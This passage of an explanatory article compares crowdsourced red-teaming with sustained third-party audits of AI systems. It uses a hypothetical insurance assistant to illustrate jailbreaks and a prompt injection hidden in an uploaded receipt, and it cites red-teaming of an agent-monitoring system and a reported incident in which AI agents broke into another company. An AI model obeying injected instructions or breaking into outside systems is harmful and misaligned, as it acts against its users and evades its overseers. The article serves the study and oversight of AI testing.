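# One-time crowdsourced red-teaming and sustained third-party audits of AI systems: what each finds and how to combine them

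## What the two methods are and how they differ

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to learn how it can. A crowdsourced red-teaming exercise is open to many outside testers for a few days or weeks, and usually offers prizes. A third-party audit is a structured examination of a system, and often of its developer's practices, by an independent body. It tends to occupy a handful of people for months. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use both to look for problems their own staff have missed, and the two can reveal quite different things about the same product.

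Suppose a health insurer builds an assistant named Alder for its members. Alder runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies. Members ask it what their policy covers, upload letters and receipts for it to read, and have it file claims. The insurer has set three rules: Alder must not diagnose anyone, reveal one member's records to another, or file a claim before the member confirms it.

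One weekend the insurer gives 400 strangers test accounts and offers prizes for getting Alder to break its rules. One tester keeps rewording a refused question until Alder offers a diagnosis. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give output its safeguards should block. If the same trick worked across many requests, it would be a universal jailbreak. Another tester uploads a receipt containing a line of text that tells Alder to file an extra claim, and Alder files it. This is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads that makes it act against its user's or operator's wishes. A third tester, who isn't attacking anything, asks in Vietnamese how much of a bill she must pay herself and gets the wrong figure, although Alder gives the right one in English.

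The prizes require a rule for counting and a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If the testers send 20,000 messages and the judge accepts 600 successes, the rate is 3%. If those messages make up 5,000 conversations, and each conversation counts as one attempt with at most one success, the rate is 12%.

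Then five auditors spend six months on Alder, reading its written instructions, logs and member complaints and interviewing the engineers. They find that when the claims database responds slowly, the software around the model treats the member's silence as a confirmation. They also find that an engineer reported this in March and a manager closed the report without a fix. Testers at the weekend event could not have learned about the closed report, and would have encountered the slow database only by chance.

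The event and the audit take almost the same amount of labour. If each of the 400 testers works for 12 hours, the weekend takes 4,800 hours, while five auditors working 37 hours a week for 26 weeks put in 4,810. But each tester had at most 12 hours to understand Alder, and the audit team may not include a Vietnamese speaker. The event was more likely to achieve wide coverage, which is the share of relevant uses, users, languages and failure types that a test reaches. The audit had more depth because it followed one line of inquiry to the cause and the worst consequence.

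Each of these discoveries is a flaw, a repeatable way in which a system departs from what its developer or the law says it should do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared flaw-reporting system, uses a wider definition that includes breaches of implicit policies. It distinguishes flaws from incidents, which are real events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw must be repeatable because language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a strange reply that nobody can produce again is weak evidence. For the same reason, a test needs to be reproducible, meaning that another team, given the record of the test, should get the same finding.

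### The four choices behind the contrast

For each test of Alder, the insurer made four decisions, each of which it could have made independently of the others. The differences between the two tests therefore don't all come from one being crowdsourced and the other being an audit.

- **How many testers.** More people bring more languages, occupations and ideas, though many of them will find the same thing.
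- **How long they have.** Time allows a tester to follow up a lead, wait for a rare condition or watch what happens after an update.
- **What they can see.** Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put "gray-box" access between the two, for example when testers can read a model's intermediate reasoning but not its weights. They also list sources that have little to do with the model, such as board minutes and staff interviews. Alder's auditors needed those sources more than they needed the weights.
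- **What they are working for.** A reward for each finding favours flaws that a tester can demonstrate quickly and that a judge can count. A fee for a report leaves room for a cause, a doubt, or the statement that a serious search found nothing.

Many real tests mix these settings. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, so it can combine a crowd and a reward per finding with a duration of months or years. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) reported that Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in the previous year for finding problems in its software, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were starting bounties. Even a long bounty is not an audit, because its participants usually work from outside and its rules determine what they look for. Google's programme, as the paper describes it, defines four categories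 of prompt attack, accepts three of them and sends reports about harmful content to other channels.

Short tests can have deep access. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff red-teamed part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and their organisations published an analysis. The work resembled an audit in that it involved few people, inside access and a written report, but it took less than a week. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root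 cause investigations* reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation of such misbehaviour could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

A small team can also do adversarial work within a long relationship. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of cooperation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI's specialists had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. On further analysis, they combined these with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time. If they had stopped at their first assessment, they would have recorded both vulnerabilities as harmless. This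 is OpenAI's own account of a partnership it was pleased with.

A third-party evaluation can be brief, and the tester doesn't always choose its length. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

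These choices make the two methods hard to compare. If each of the four had only two settings, there would be 16 possible designs, and the two tests of Alder differ on all four. The tests can't establish that auditors are better than crowds at finding failures in the claims process, because the auditors also had more time each, saw the logs, talked to the engineers and had no reason to hurry towards a prize. Any of these could explain the difference in results. To learn whether access was the reason, the insurer would have to hold the other three choices fixed, for instance by giving a second team of five the same six months and fee but only a test account. Few developers will pay for that, so most comparisons change several things at once, and a reader should ask which ones before crediting the method.

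### Who tests, and who chooses the testers

Testing also varies in how independent it is of the developer. The developer does first-party testing itself, people it selects or contracts do second-party testing, and people independent of it do third-party testing. Longpre argues the three complement each other. In-house teams have expertise and the deepest access, but he estimated that general-purpose AI systems already reached about a billion people in tens of languages, and no internal team is likely to speak them all fluently. Third parties can include lawyers, doctors, journalists and ordinary users, and they have the least reason to please the developer.

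The line between second and third parties isn't always clear. Longpre places the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, in the second party, alongside OpenAI's network of selected red-teamers. Brundage and colleagues cite the same institute's testing as evidence of what third parties can achieve. They seem to disagree because they focus on different facts. The institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but it doesn't have the developer's commercial interests.

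A test's independence depends on who picked the testers, who pays them, who set the questions and who can stop publication. Using a crowd doesn't guarantee independence. If the insurer wrote the tasks for the weekend, chose the judge and kept the results, then 400 outsiders took part in something close to an in-house test. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop in October 2024 that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

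Auditors face a similar problem, because developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, as Brundage and colleagues observe. METR has disclosed that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond access to unreleased models and free use of products, but that even these give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, according to NPR. The concern is greater for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Anthropic has made such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture and that OpenAI has begun to plan the same with four organisations.

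### Where the methods came from

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Its precursors include the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. They sort the established practice into three types: arguing the strongest case against the prevailing view, simulating an attack or a disaster, and probing a real system for vulnerabilities. A traditional red team might use all three on an organisation's people and procedures as well as its machines.

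Crowdsourced red-teaming of AI grew out of computer security. Companies and governments treated hackers mainly as criminals in the 1980s, but attitudes softened, and in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about weak security. Software firms then began to release products faster and test them less beforehand, relying on outsiders to report flaws. By the early 2010s, bug bounties at firms such as Google and Facebook had made this normal professional practice. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 to look for offensive and false output as well as security holes. In 2022 Anthropic reported on red-teaming by paid crowdworkers, who judged for themselves what was harmful, and in 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference hosted a public red-teaming event.

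Some security professionals dislike how the meaning of "red-teaming" has changed. An interviewee told Singh and colleagues that his job as a red-teamer had been to tell clients they needed a risk assessment, and that attacking models was not the point. The term's history supports his view. A weekend of typing prompts into a chatbot draws on the third family, probing for vulnerabilities, and mostly leaves out scrutiny of the organisation, which now happens more often in audits.

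Audits have a separate origin in finance, where outsiders examine a company's private records and tell the public how far it can rely on the accounts. In the US, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee these auditors. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which means greater confidence in the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI, proposing four levels of assurance. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. In this kind of audit, the auditor judges a company's claims and states how confident that judgement is, using a list of flaws as only part of the evidence.

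Algorithmic auditing applies the same outside scrutiny to automated decisions. Ordinary users also test the feeds, search results and credit scores that affect them, so auditing is not limited to small teams of experts. Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor, told the 2024 workshop that AI auditors lacked a standard process and protection against retaliation, and that the companies they audited faced little accountability (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)*, 2024).

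On the same panel, Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in ordinary software. If so, bounty hunters' methods should carry over with little change. Chowdhury had said in her keynote that AI is harder to test, because its behaviour is probabilistic and the mechanism behind a harm is difficult to pin down. Each could be right about different flaws, and where Chowdhury is right, someone may still need time and access to explain a successful attack.

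In principle, a test can settle which flaws each method finds, at equal cost, that the other would miss. The event and the audit would need to cover the same version of Alder, have the same budget, and use the same rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. The budget has to include prizes, salaries and the hours that the insurer's staff spend sorting reports and answering questions, since equal hours of testing may not cost the same. If the event finds 40 distinct flaws, the audit finds 25, and 10 appear in both, then the event found 30 that the audit missed, and the audit found 15 that the event missed. Those 30 and 15 matter more than the totals, and their severity may matter more than their number. Luck can affect a single trial, because a different 400 people might have encountered the slow database, so the test should be repeated if anyone will fund more trials.

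## Deciding what the test has to establish

Before hiring anyone, the insurer has to decide what claim about Alder it wants the testing to support. "We tested it" can mean at least five different things, and good evidence for one may be worthless for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a crowdsourced event can supply | What an audit can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | One failure that someone else can reproduce | Many candidates, quickly | Fewer candidates, often with their causes |
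| One system is more robust than another | Equal attackers, effort and judging for both | A large group of attackers, split at random between the two | A fixed set of attacks to run on both |
| A failure has a certain frequency in use | A sample that resembles real use, and a reliable judge | Ordinary tasks, if the testers resemble the users | A random sample of the logs |
| A serious flaw is unlikely to remain | A search both wide and deep, with a record of its gaps | Wide coverage | Knowledge of where a flaw could hide |
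| The developer follows its stated practices | Internal records, interviews, tests of the controls | Only what an outsider can observe | All of these, if the developer grants access |

The first claim, that Alder can give a diagnosis, needs only one example, and the tester produced it in minutes. To confirm it, the insurer needs her messages, Alder's reply and a few successful repeats, regardless of who she was or what she hoped to win. If she had failed, the insurer would have learned only that one person's attempts didn't work that weekend. That wouldn't establish that Alder can't give a diagnosis, because that claim covers every message anyone could send it, in any language.

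Attack success rates from different events are hard to compare. Suppose the rate was 12% last year and 8% this year. The new version of Alder may be more robust, but this year's testers may also have been less skilled, or the judge stricter. The insurer would do better to split one group of testers at random between the two versions and give both halves the same tasks, time and judge. Even then, the result holds only for attackers like these testers. If the engineers trained the new version to refuse last year's tricks, it will do well against people who repeat them but may do no better than the old version against someone with a new trick. Auditors can easily run a fixed set of attacks on both versions, but such a set has the same weakness to a greater degree because it never adapts.

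Attackers' results can't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe the public event at DEF CON in 2023, where more than 2,200 people tried to produce 21 specified failures in eight language models. One task, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which over 1,000 succeeded. That success rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, because these people were trying to extract a number that the organisers had put there for them to find. To learn how often Alder gives Vietnamese speakers the wrong figure, the insurer would need a random sample of their real conversations and a judge who can check the sums.

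An outside crowd can sometimes disprove a claim about the developer's practices but can't confirm one. If the insurer publicly promises to answer every flaw report within a week, a tester who waits a month for a reply has shown that it broke the promise once. No tester can confirm that the insurer keeps the promise, because she can't check how it treated everyone else's reports.

### What a clean result is worth

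Suppose Alder gives a wrong figure in a fraction p of ordinary conversations, and testers check n of these conversations, drawn at random. Each has a 1 − p chance of being correct, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely.

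To find that value, we set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

If Alder has a million conversations a month, a rate just under 0.1% still means almost 1,000 wrong figures a month. Testers would need three million conversations without a failure to bound the rate at one in a million. A single failure in 3,000 conversations raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

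The rule depends on three conditions, and real tests often break them.

- The trials must be independent. If the 3,000 conversations are really 100 questions, each in 30 wordings, and Alder's errors depend on the question rather than the wording, the testers have something closer to 100 trials. The bound is then about 3%.
- The sample must resemble real use. Alder filed claims without confirmation when the database was slow, so any number of clean trials on a quiet weekend would leave that failure out.
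- The judge must recognise failures. If the judge misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean conversations are worth about 1,500, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

The bound doesn't apply to someone who chooses the inputs, because it limits an average over ordinary conversations. Suppose a phrase makes Alder reveal another member's records every time, but turns up in only one ordinary conversation in ten million. The chance that 3,000 random conversations include it is about 0.03%, so the testers will almost certainly report a clean result. Their bound of 0.1% will be correct for ordinary members, but an attacker who knows the phrase will succeed on every attempt.

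An attacker who knows nothing can keep trying. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This is the same calculation as before, except that more trials now help the attacker. A rate of 0.1% may be tolerable when the harm is a wrong figure that a member can query, but it is no protection when one success exposes a medical record and attempts are free.

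Random testing therefore can't support the claim that no serious flaw is likely to remain in a system that people will attack. An adversarial search can partly support that claim if the record states who searched, for how long, with what access, and which parts of the system nobody reached. The overlap between testers' findings can also help estimate how many flaws they missed, but the assumptions behind the estimate need to be checked too. The testers' skill and persistence matter as well as the hours they spend, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent showed.

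### Scope and independence

When Miranda Bogen started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, one of the first things people asked her was what an audit is. Her team looked at what she estimates were hundreds of assessments and sorted them along two dimensions, scope and independence (Bogen, 2025, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*).

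Assessments range in scope from broad to narrow. In an exploratory assessment, people probe a system without deciding in advance what to look for. A structured assessment works through a list of possible harms. A focused one investigates a single harm in detail, including how the system interacts with the people and institutions around it. A specific one checks a single precise measurement or commitment, and the result is close to true or false.

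Independence generally increases from first-party to third-party testing, though Bogen allows that a company's own risk staff can be moderately independent. Bogen argues that more independent testers tend to have less access. People with no ties to a company can speak freely but often can't see its logs or check that the data it hands over is accurate.

Her example of a narrow assessment with fairly high independence is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific measure of bias. People can compare the results across companies, but such audits are poorly suited to finding discrimination that the measure doesn't capture, and people still dispute whether the chosen measures reveal much. By contrast, a company's own exploratory red-teaming before release has low independence and a very broad scope, and it happens early enough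 for the company to fix what it finds.

The insurer's weekend was a structured assessment, less exploratory than it appeared, because the prizes rewarded breaches of three known rules. The person who found the Vietnamese error had ignored the prizes. The weekend was also only moderately independent, because the insurer set the rules. To establish that flaws exist, the insurer should leave the scope wide. Measuring how often flaws occur or checking compliance with stated practices requires a narrow scope, because the testers must agree beforehand on what they are counting or checking. Showing that no serious flaw remains is harder, because it requires a search that is both wide and deep, and one engagement is unlikely to do both well.

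Contracts and laws can give independent testers more access than they would otherwise get, and Illinois has now passed a law that does so.

### Red-teaming as display

A company can benefit from a red-teaming exercise without learning anything from it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviews past exercises and research and finds that they differed in purpose, in what they tested and in what happened to the results. It concludes that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning a precaution that reassures people more than it protects them. Bogen similarly worries about companies that answer any concern by saying they are already red-teaming.

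Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, such as the release of private information, and works badly for contested ideas such as fairness. They say it can't serve as a seal of approval, because it assesses a system only on the tests people ran. At DEF CON the organisers fixed all 21 tasks in advance, which in the researchers' view ruled out finding "unknown unknowns", and some participants said the exercise wasn't really red-teaming. The researchers also think an exercise achieves little if nobody has set aside staff and money to fix the problems it finds.

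Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, also object that red-teaming bears on only one of the five principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, that systems should be safe and effective. Red-teaming can't supply privacy protections, an explanation of a decision or a human to appeal to, so even a perfect weekend of attacks on Alder wouldn't give a member a way to challenge a refused claim. It also doesn't address whether anyone needs the technology.

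Friedler and colleagues still saw value in the DEF CON event. It let students and community advocates take part in testing that companies had mostly kept to their own professionals, and it included harmless prompts like those ordinary users might send. They thought its openness could become a useful norm for AI red-teaming, since security teams have traditionally worked in private. They also suggested that a broad, open process can find unexpected failures, so their criticism of DEF CON is partly about its fixed tasks and not about crowds as such.

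The criticism is strongest when a developer uses an event to claim that its product is safe or its practices are sound. It does little to discredit a particular flaw found there. If a tester at a publicity stunt gets Alder to reveal someone's records, the flaw is as real as if an auditor had found it. The insurer can guard against misuse of the event by publishing beforehand which claim the event is meant to support, who will fix the flaws and what result would delay a release. Bogen recommends something close to this because she has seen companies call a finding interesting and then carry on as planned.

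### What current rules ask for

Most of the new testing rules apply to companies that train the largest models, so they would not cover the insurer, which only built a product on one.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring red-teaming. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate those models with standardised methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't require outsiders to do the attacking, so a crowdsourced event could supply part of this testing if it addressed the relevant risks and left a proper record. The accompanying voluntary code of practice goes further. It commits companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. A crowd of strangers would struggle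 to meet that standard for risks such as biological weapons.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. According to DLA Piper (2026), all three require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer in those two states could use a crowdsourced event as evidence for its risk assessment, but it would still need the written framework.

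Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does require some developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It covers those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

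The auditor's report has to state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. This work needs an auditor, because weekend testers don't have the records or anyone to sign for them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

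The audit supports little beyond the claim that a developer follows its stated practices. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance at a company with lax thresholds. The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude the exposure of one patient's record. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

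Outside attackers can contribute under a separate provision. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the defences against those risks, and the developer's transparency reports must state how much outside evaluators took part. A crowdsourced event could be one such assessment. The text sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so a developer could apparently satisfy the reporting duty by disclosing that very little testing of this kind took place.

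California passed two further laws in September 2026 that deal with auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They have an incentive to do so because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

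AB 1405 is stricter about who may call themselves an auditor. From January 2029, only people on a state register may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The bill also bars registered auditors from evaluating their own work (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Their reports must state what they failed to assess within the agreed scope and any material gaps in their access, so an audit team without a Vietnamese speaker would have to report that gap if its scope included Vietnamese members. On a plain reading, testers who only look for jailbreaks aren't conducting a covered audit and needn't register, but a firm that sold their weekend of testing as proof of legal compliance probably would have to.

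President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment and oversight by an independent board committee. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside "auditor or evaluator" has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of work.

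A crowdsourced event could do part of that work, because it produces a known set of attacks for checking a company's detection. If a judge accepts 600 attacks as successful and the company's monitoring flagged 420 of them, the monitoring missed 30%. An evaluator with inside access would still have to find out whether anyone acted on the 420 alerts.

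## Estimating what many short-term and a few long-term testers will find

Suppose the insurer can pay for 2,000 hours of testing. It could hire 200 people for 10 hours each or five auditors for 400 hours each. Basic probability is enough to work out which flaws each group would probably find and which facts about the testers most affect the answer.

### The chance that someone finds a flaw

Take one flaw, i, and let p_ij be the chance that tester j finds it. She then misses it with probability 1 − p_ij. If m testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it, so:

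P(at least one finds flaw i) = 1 − (1 − p_i1) × (1 − p_i2) × … × (1 − p_im)

Three testers who each have a 10% chance will find the flaw 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time.

Each tester needs a separate probability of finding each flaw because people notice different things. A billing clerk may spot a wrong total at once but never think of hiding an instruction in a receipt. These probabilities also depend on the circumstances of the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change what red-teaming finds.

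Finding some flaws also takes preparation. A tester may have to learn how claims move through the insurer's systems before she can try anything useful. If this setup takes s of her T hours, she has T − s productive hours, or none if s exceeds T. If she then finds the flaw at a steady rate of r per productive hour, her chance of finding it in h productive hours is 1 − e^(−rh), where e is about 2.718. If r is 0.2, ten productive hours give her a chance of 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

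The crowd and the auditors are equally likely to find a flaw that needs no setup and that anyone could notice, if they work the same number of hours. If testers find such a flaw at a rate of 0.001 per hour, they have an 86% chance of finding it in 2,000 hours, however many people share the hours. The groups differ only on flaws that take a particular background or long preparation to find.

### Two flaws and 2,000 hours

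Flaw A resembles the wrong figure that Alder gives in Vietnamese. Only 2% of people have the background to notice it. They find it at a rate of 0.2 times per hour, while everyone else could look for years without finding it.

A crowd member picked at random has a 2% chance of having the right background and, if she has it, an 86% chance of finding the flaw in 10 hours, so her overall chance is about 1.73%. For 200 such people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0173)²⁰⁰, or about 97%. An auditor with the right background would be practically certain to find the flaw in 400 hours, but the chance that at least one of the five auditors has it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

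Flaw B resembles the failure in which Alder's software treats silence as a confirmation. Finding it takes 40 hours of setup, after which each tester finds it at a rate of 0.001 per hour. Nobody in the crowd has 40 hours, so the crowd's chance of finding it is zero. Each auditor has 360 hours left after setup, or 1,800 for the team, which gives the team a chance of 1 − e^(−1.8), or about 83%.

These numbers are invented, and the results change a lot with the assumptions.

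| How the insurer spends the 2,000 hours | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people for 10 hours | 97% | 0% |
| The same, but only 0.2% of those who sign up have the background | 29% | 0% |
| The same as the first row, but the crowd shares its preparation | 92% | 62% |
| 40 people for 50 hours | 55% | 33% |
| 5 auditors for 400 hours | 10% | 83% |
| 5 auditors for 360 hours, plus 10 specialists for 20 hours | 98% | 80% |

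The second row shows the effect of recruiting a large crowd of similar people, which has little of the variety that makes a crowd useful. Two per cent of the insurer's members may read Vietnamese, but if it advertises the event only on an English-language security forum, the share among its testers could be a tenth of that. It would still have 200 testers, but less than a third of the original chance of finding flaw A.

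In the third row, four people spend all their time preparing and writing notes, and the other 196 each spend five hours learning from those notes. That leaves 980 productive hours for flaw B, which the crowd previously had no chance of finding. The chance of finding flaw A falls slightly because everyone has less time to search. The calculation assumes that people can divide 40 hours of preparation into four parts and teach it in five hours, which is plausible for a guide to the claims process but less so for the judgement an auditor develops by reading logs for a month. People competing for prizes also have a reason to keep their notes to themselves.

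The last row looks best, but it depends on the insurer guessing which backgrounds might matter. If one of the ten specialists reads Vietnamese, she has a 98% chance of finding flaw A in 20 hours, and the time the specialists take lowers the chance of finding flaw B by only a few points. Without her, the chance of finding flaw A goes back to 10%. Hiring specialists therefore works well for gaps the insurer can name in advance, while a crowd is better protection against gaps nobody has thought of.

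The formula also assumes that testers work independently, given their backgrounds. If all 200 read the same guide to jailbreaking and try its tricks in the same order, they behave more like one tester, so the formula overstates their chance of success. An audit team can lose independence too, for instance if its leader decides in the first week that the claims software is sound and nobody looks at it again. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which describes an assembly-line process for teams that look for software bugs, offers evidence that teams do better when they search broadly before going deep. Auditors who work this way can make up some of the coverage they lose by having fewer people.

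### What the reports reveal about unreported flaws

The insurer can't put real numbers into this model for flaws it doesn't know about. But once a test is under way, the insurer can check how often different testers report the same flaw. If almost every new report repeats an old one, testers like these have probably found most of the flaws they will find.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw as f₁/n, where n is the number of valid reports so far and f₁ is the number of flaws that appear in exactly one of them. If testers have filed 200 valid reports and 30 flaws appear only once, the estimated chance is 30/200, or 15%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

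This works because the next report should behave much like one picked at random from the 200 and treated as the latest to arrive. The picked report is new if none of the other 199 describes the same flaw. That is true of exactly 30 reports, so the chance that the picked report is new is 15%, and the chance for the next real report should be about the same.

With only 200 reports, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any mix of common and rare flaws. With 95% confidence, it limits the error to 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n), or 36 percentage points for 200 reports. The insurer would need about 10,000 reports to reduce the limit to five points. The error is usually much smaller than this limit. A count of 30 typically varies by about √30, or five or six, which would move the estimate by about three points either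 way.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the same fraction to developers deciding whether to release software. They show that it is slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of the runs, so a single test does not reliably give an upper bound.

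A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new flaws a further round of testing would find. Suppose the 200 reports describe 55 flaws: 30 reported once, 12 twice, 6 three times, 3 four times, and 4 common ones reported 20, 25, 31 and 40 times. For another 200 reports, the formula adds the number of flaws reported an odd number of times and subtracts the number reported an even number of times. The four common flaws cancel out because two have odd counts and two have even counts, leaving 30 − 12 + 6 − 3 = 21 new flaws. That is fewer than the 30 expected if the rate of new flaws stayed at 15% of reports, because new flaws become rarer as testing continues.

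According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), the formula works well when the number of additional reports is no larger than the original number, but can become unstable beyond that. If the insurer asks about 600 more reports, three times the original number, the formula multiplies each count by a power of three. The single flaw with 40 reports then adds minus 3⁴⁰, or about minus 12 quintillion, flaws to the estimate.

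Both estimates assume that reports are independent draws from a fixed population, and the rules of a test can easily violate this assumption. If 100 people copy a known jailbreak from a forum and resubmit it, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 15% to 30/300, or 10%, although none of them searched for anything. Prizes that go only to the first person to report a flaw raise the estimate instead. Testers who learn that a flaw has already been reported won't bother to file it, so the insurer might receive 55 reports of 55 different flaws and estimate a 100% chance that the next report will describe a new one. The same happens in a well-run audit, because auditors divide the work to avoid duplicate findings. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note a similar problem with public bug archives, where most defects have a single entry no matter how many users encountered them.

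The insurer can avoid part of this by hiding each tester's reports from the others until the event ends and by paying something for duplicates. Neither step corrects for a narrow scope. If the prizes cover only breaches of Alder's three rules, the estimate will too, and it will leave out the wrong figure in Vietnamese.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the next report from the same kind of tester. Ten-hour testers have no chance of finding flaw B, so their reports could bring the estimate close to zero while flaw B remained. The estimate would be correct for those testers, but the insurer couldn't use it to judge what an attacker with 50 hours might find. It also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a leaked medical record, and it holds only for the version tested, because fixing one flaw can expose others that users couldn't previously reach.

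### Evidence from software security

Researchers have studied the search for software bugs for much longer than they have studied AI red-teaming, and some of their results apply directly to the choice between more testers and more time.

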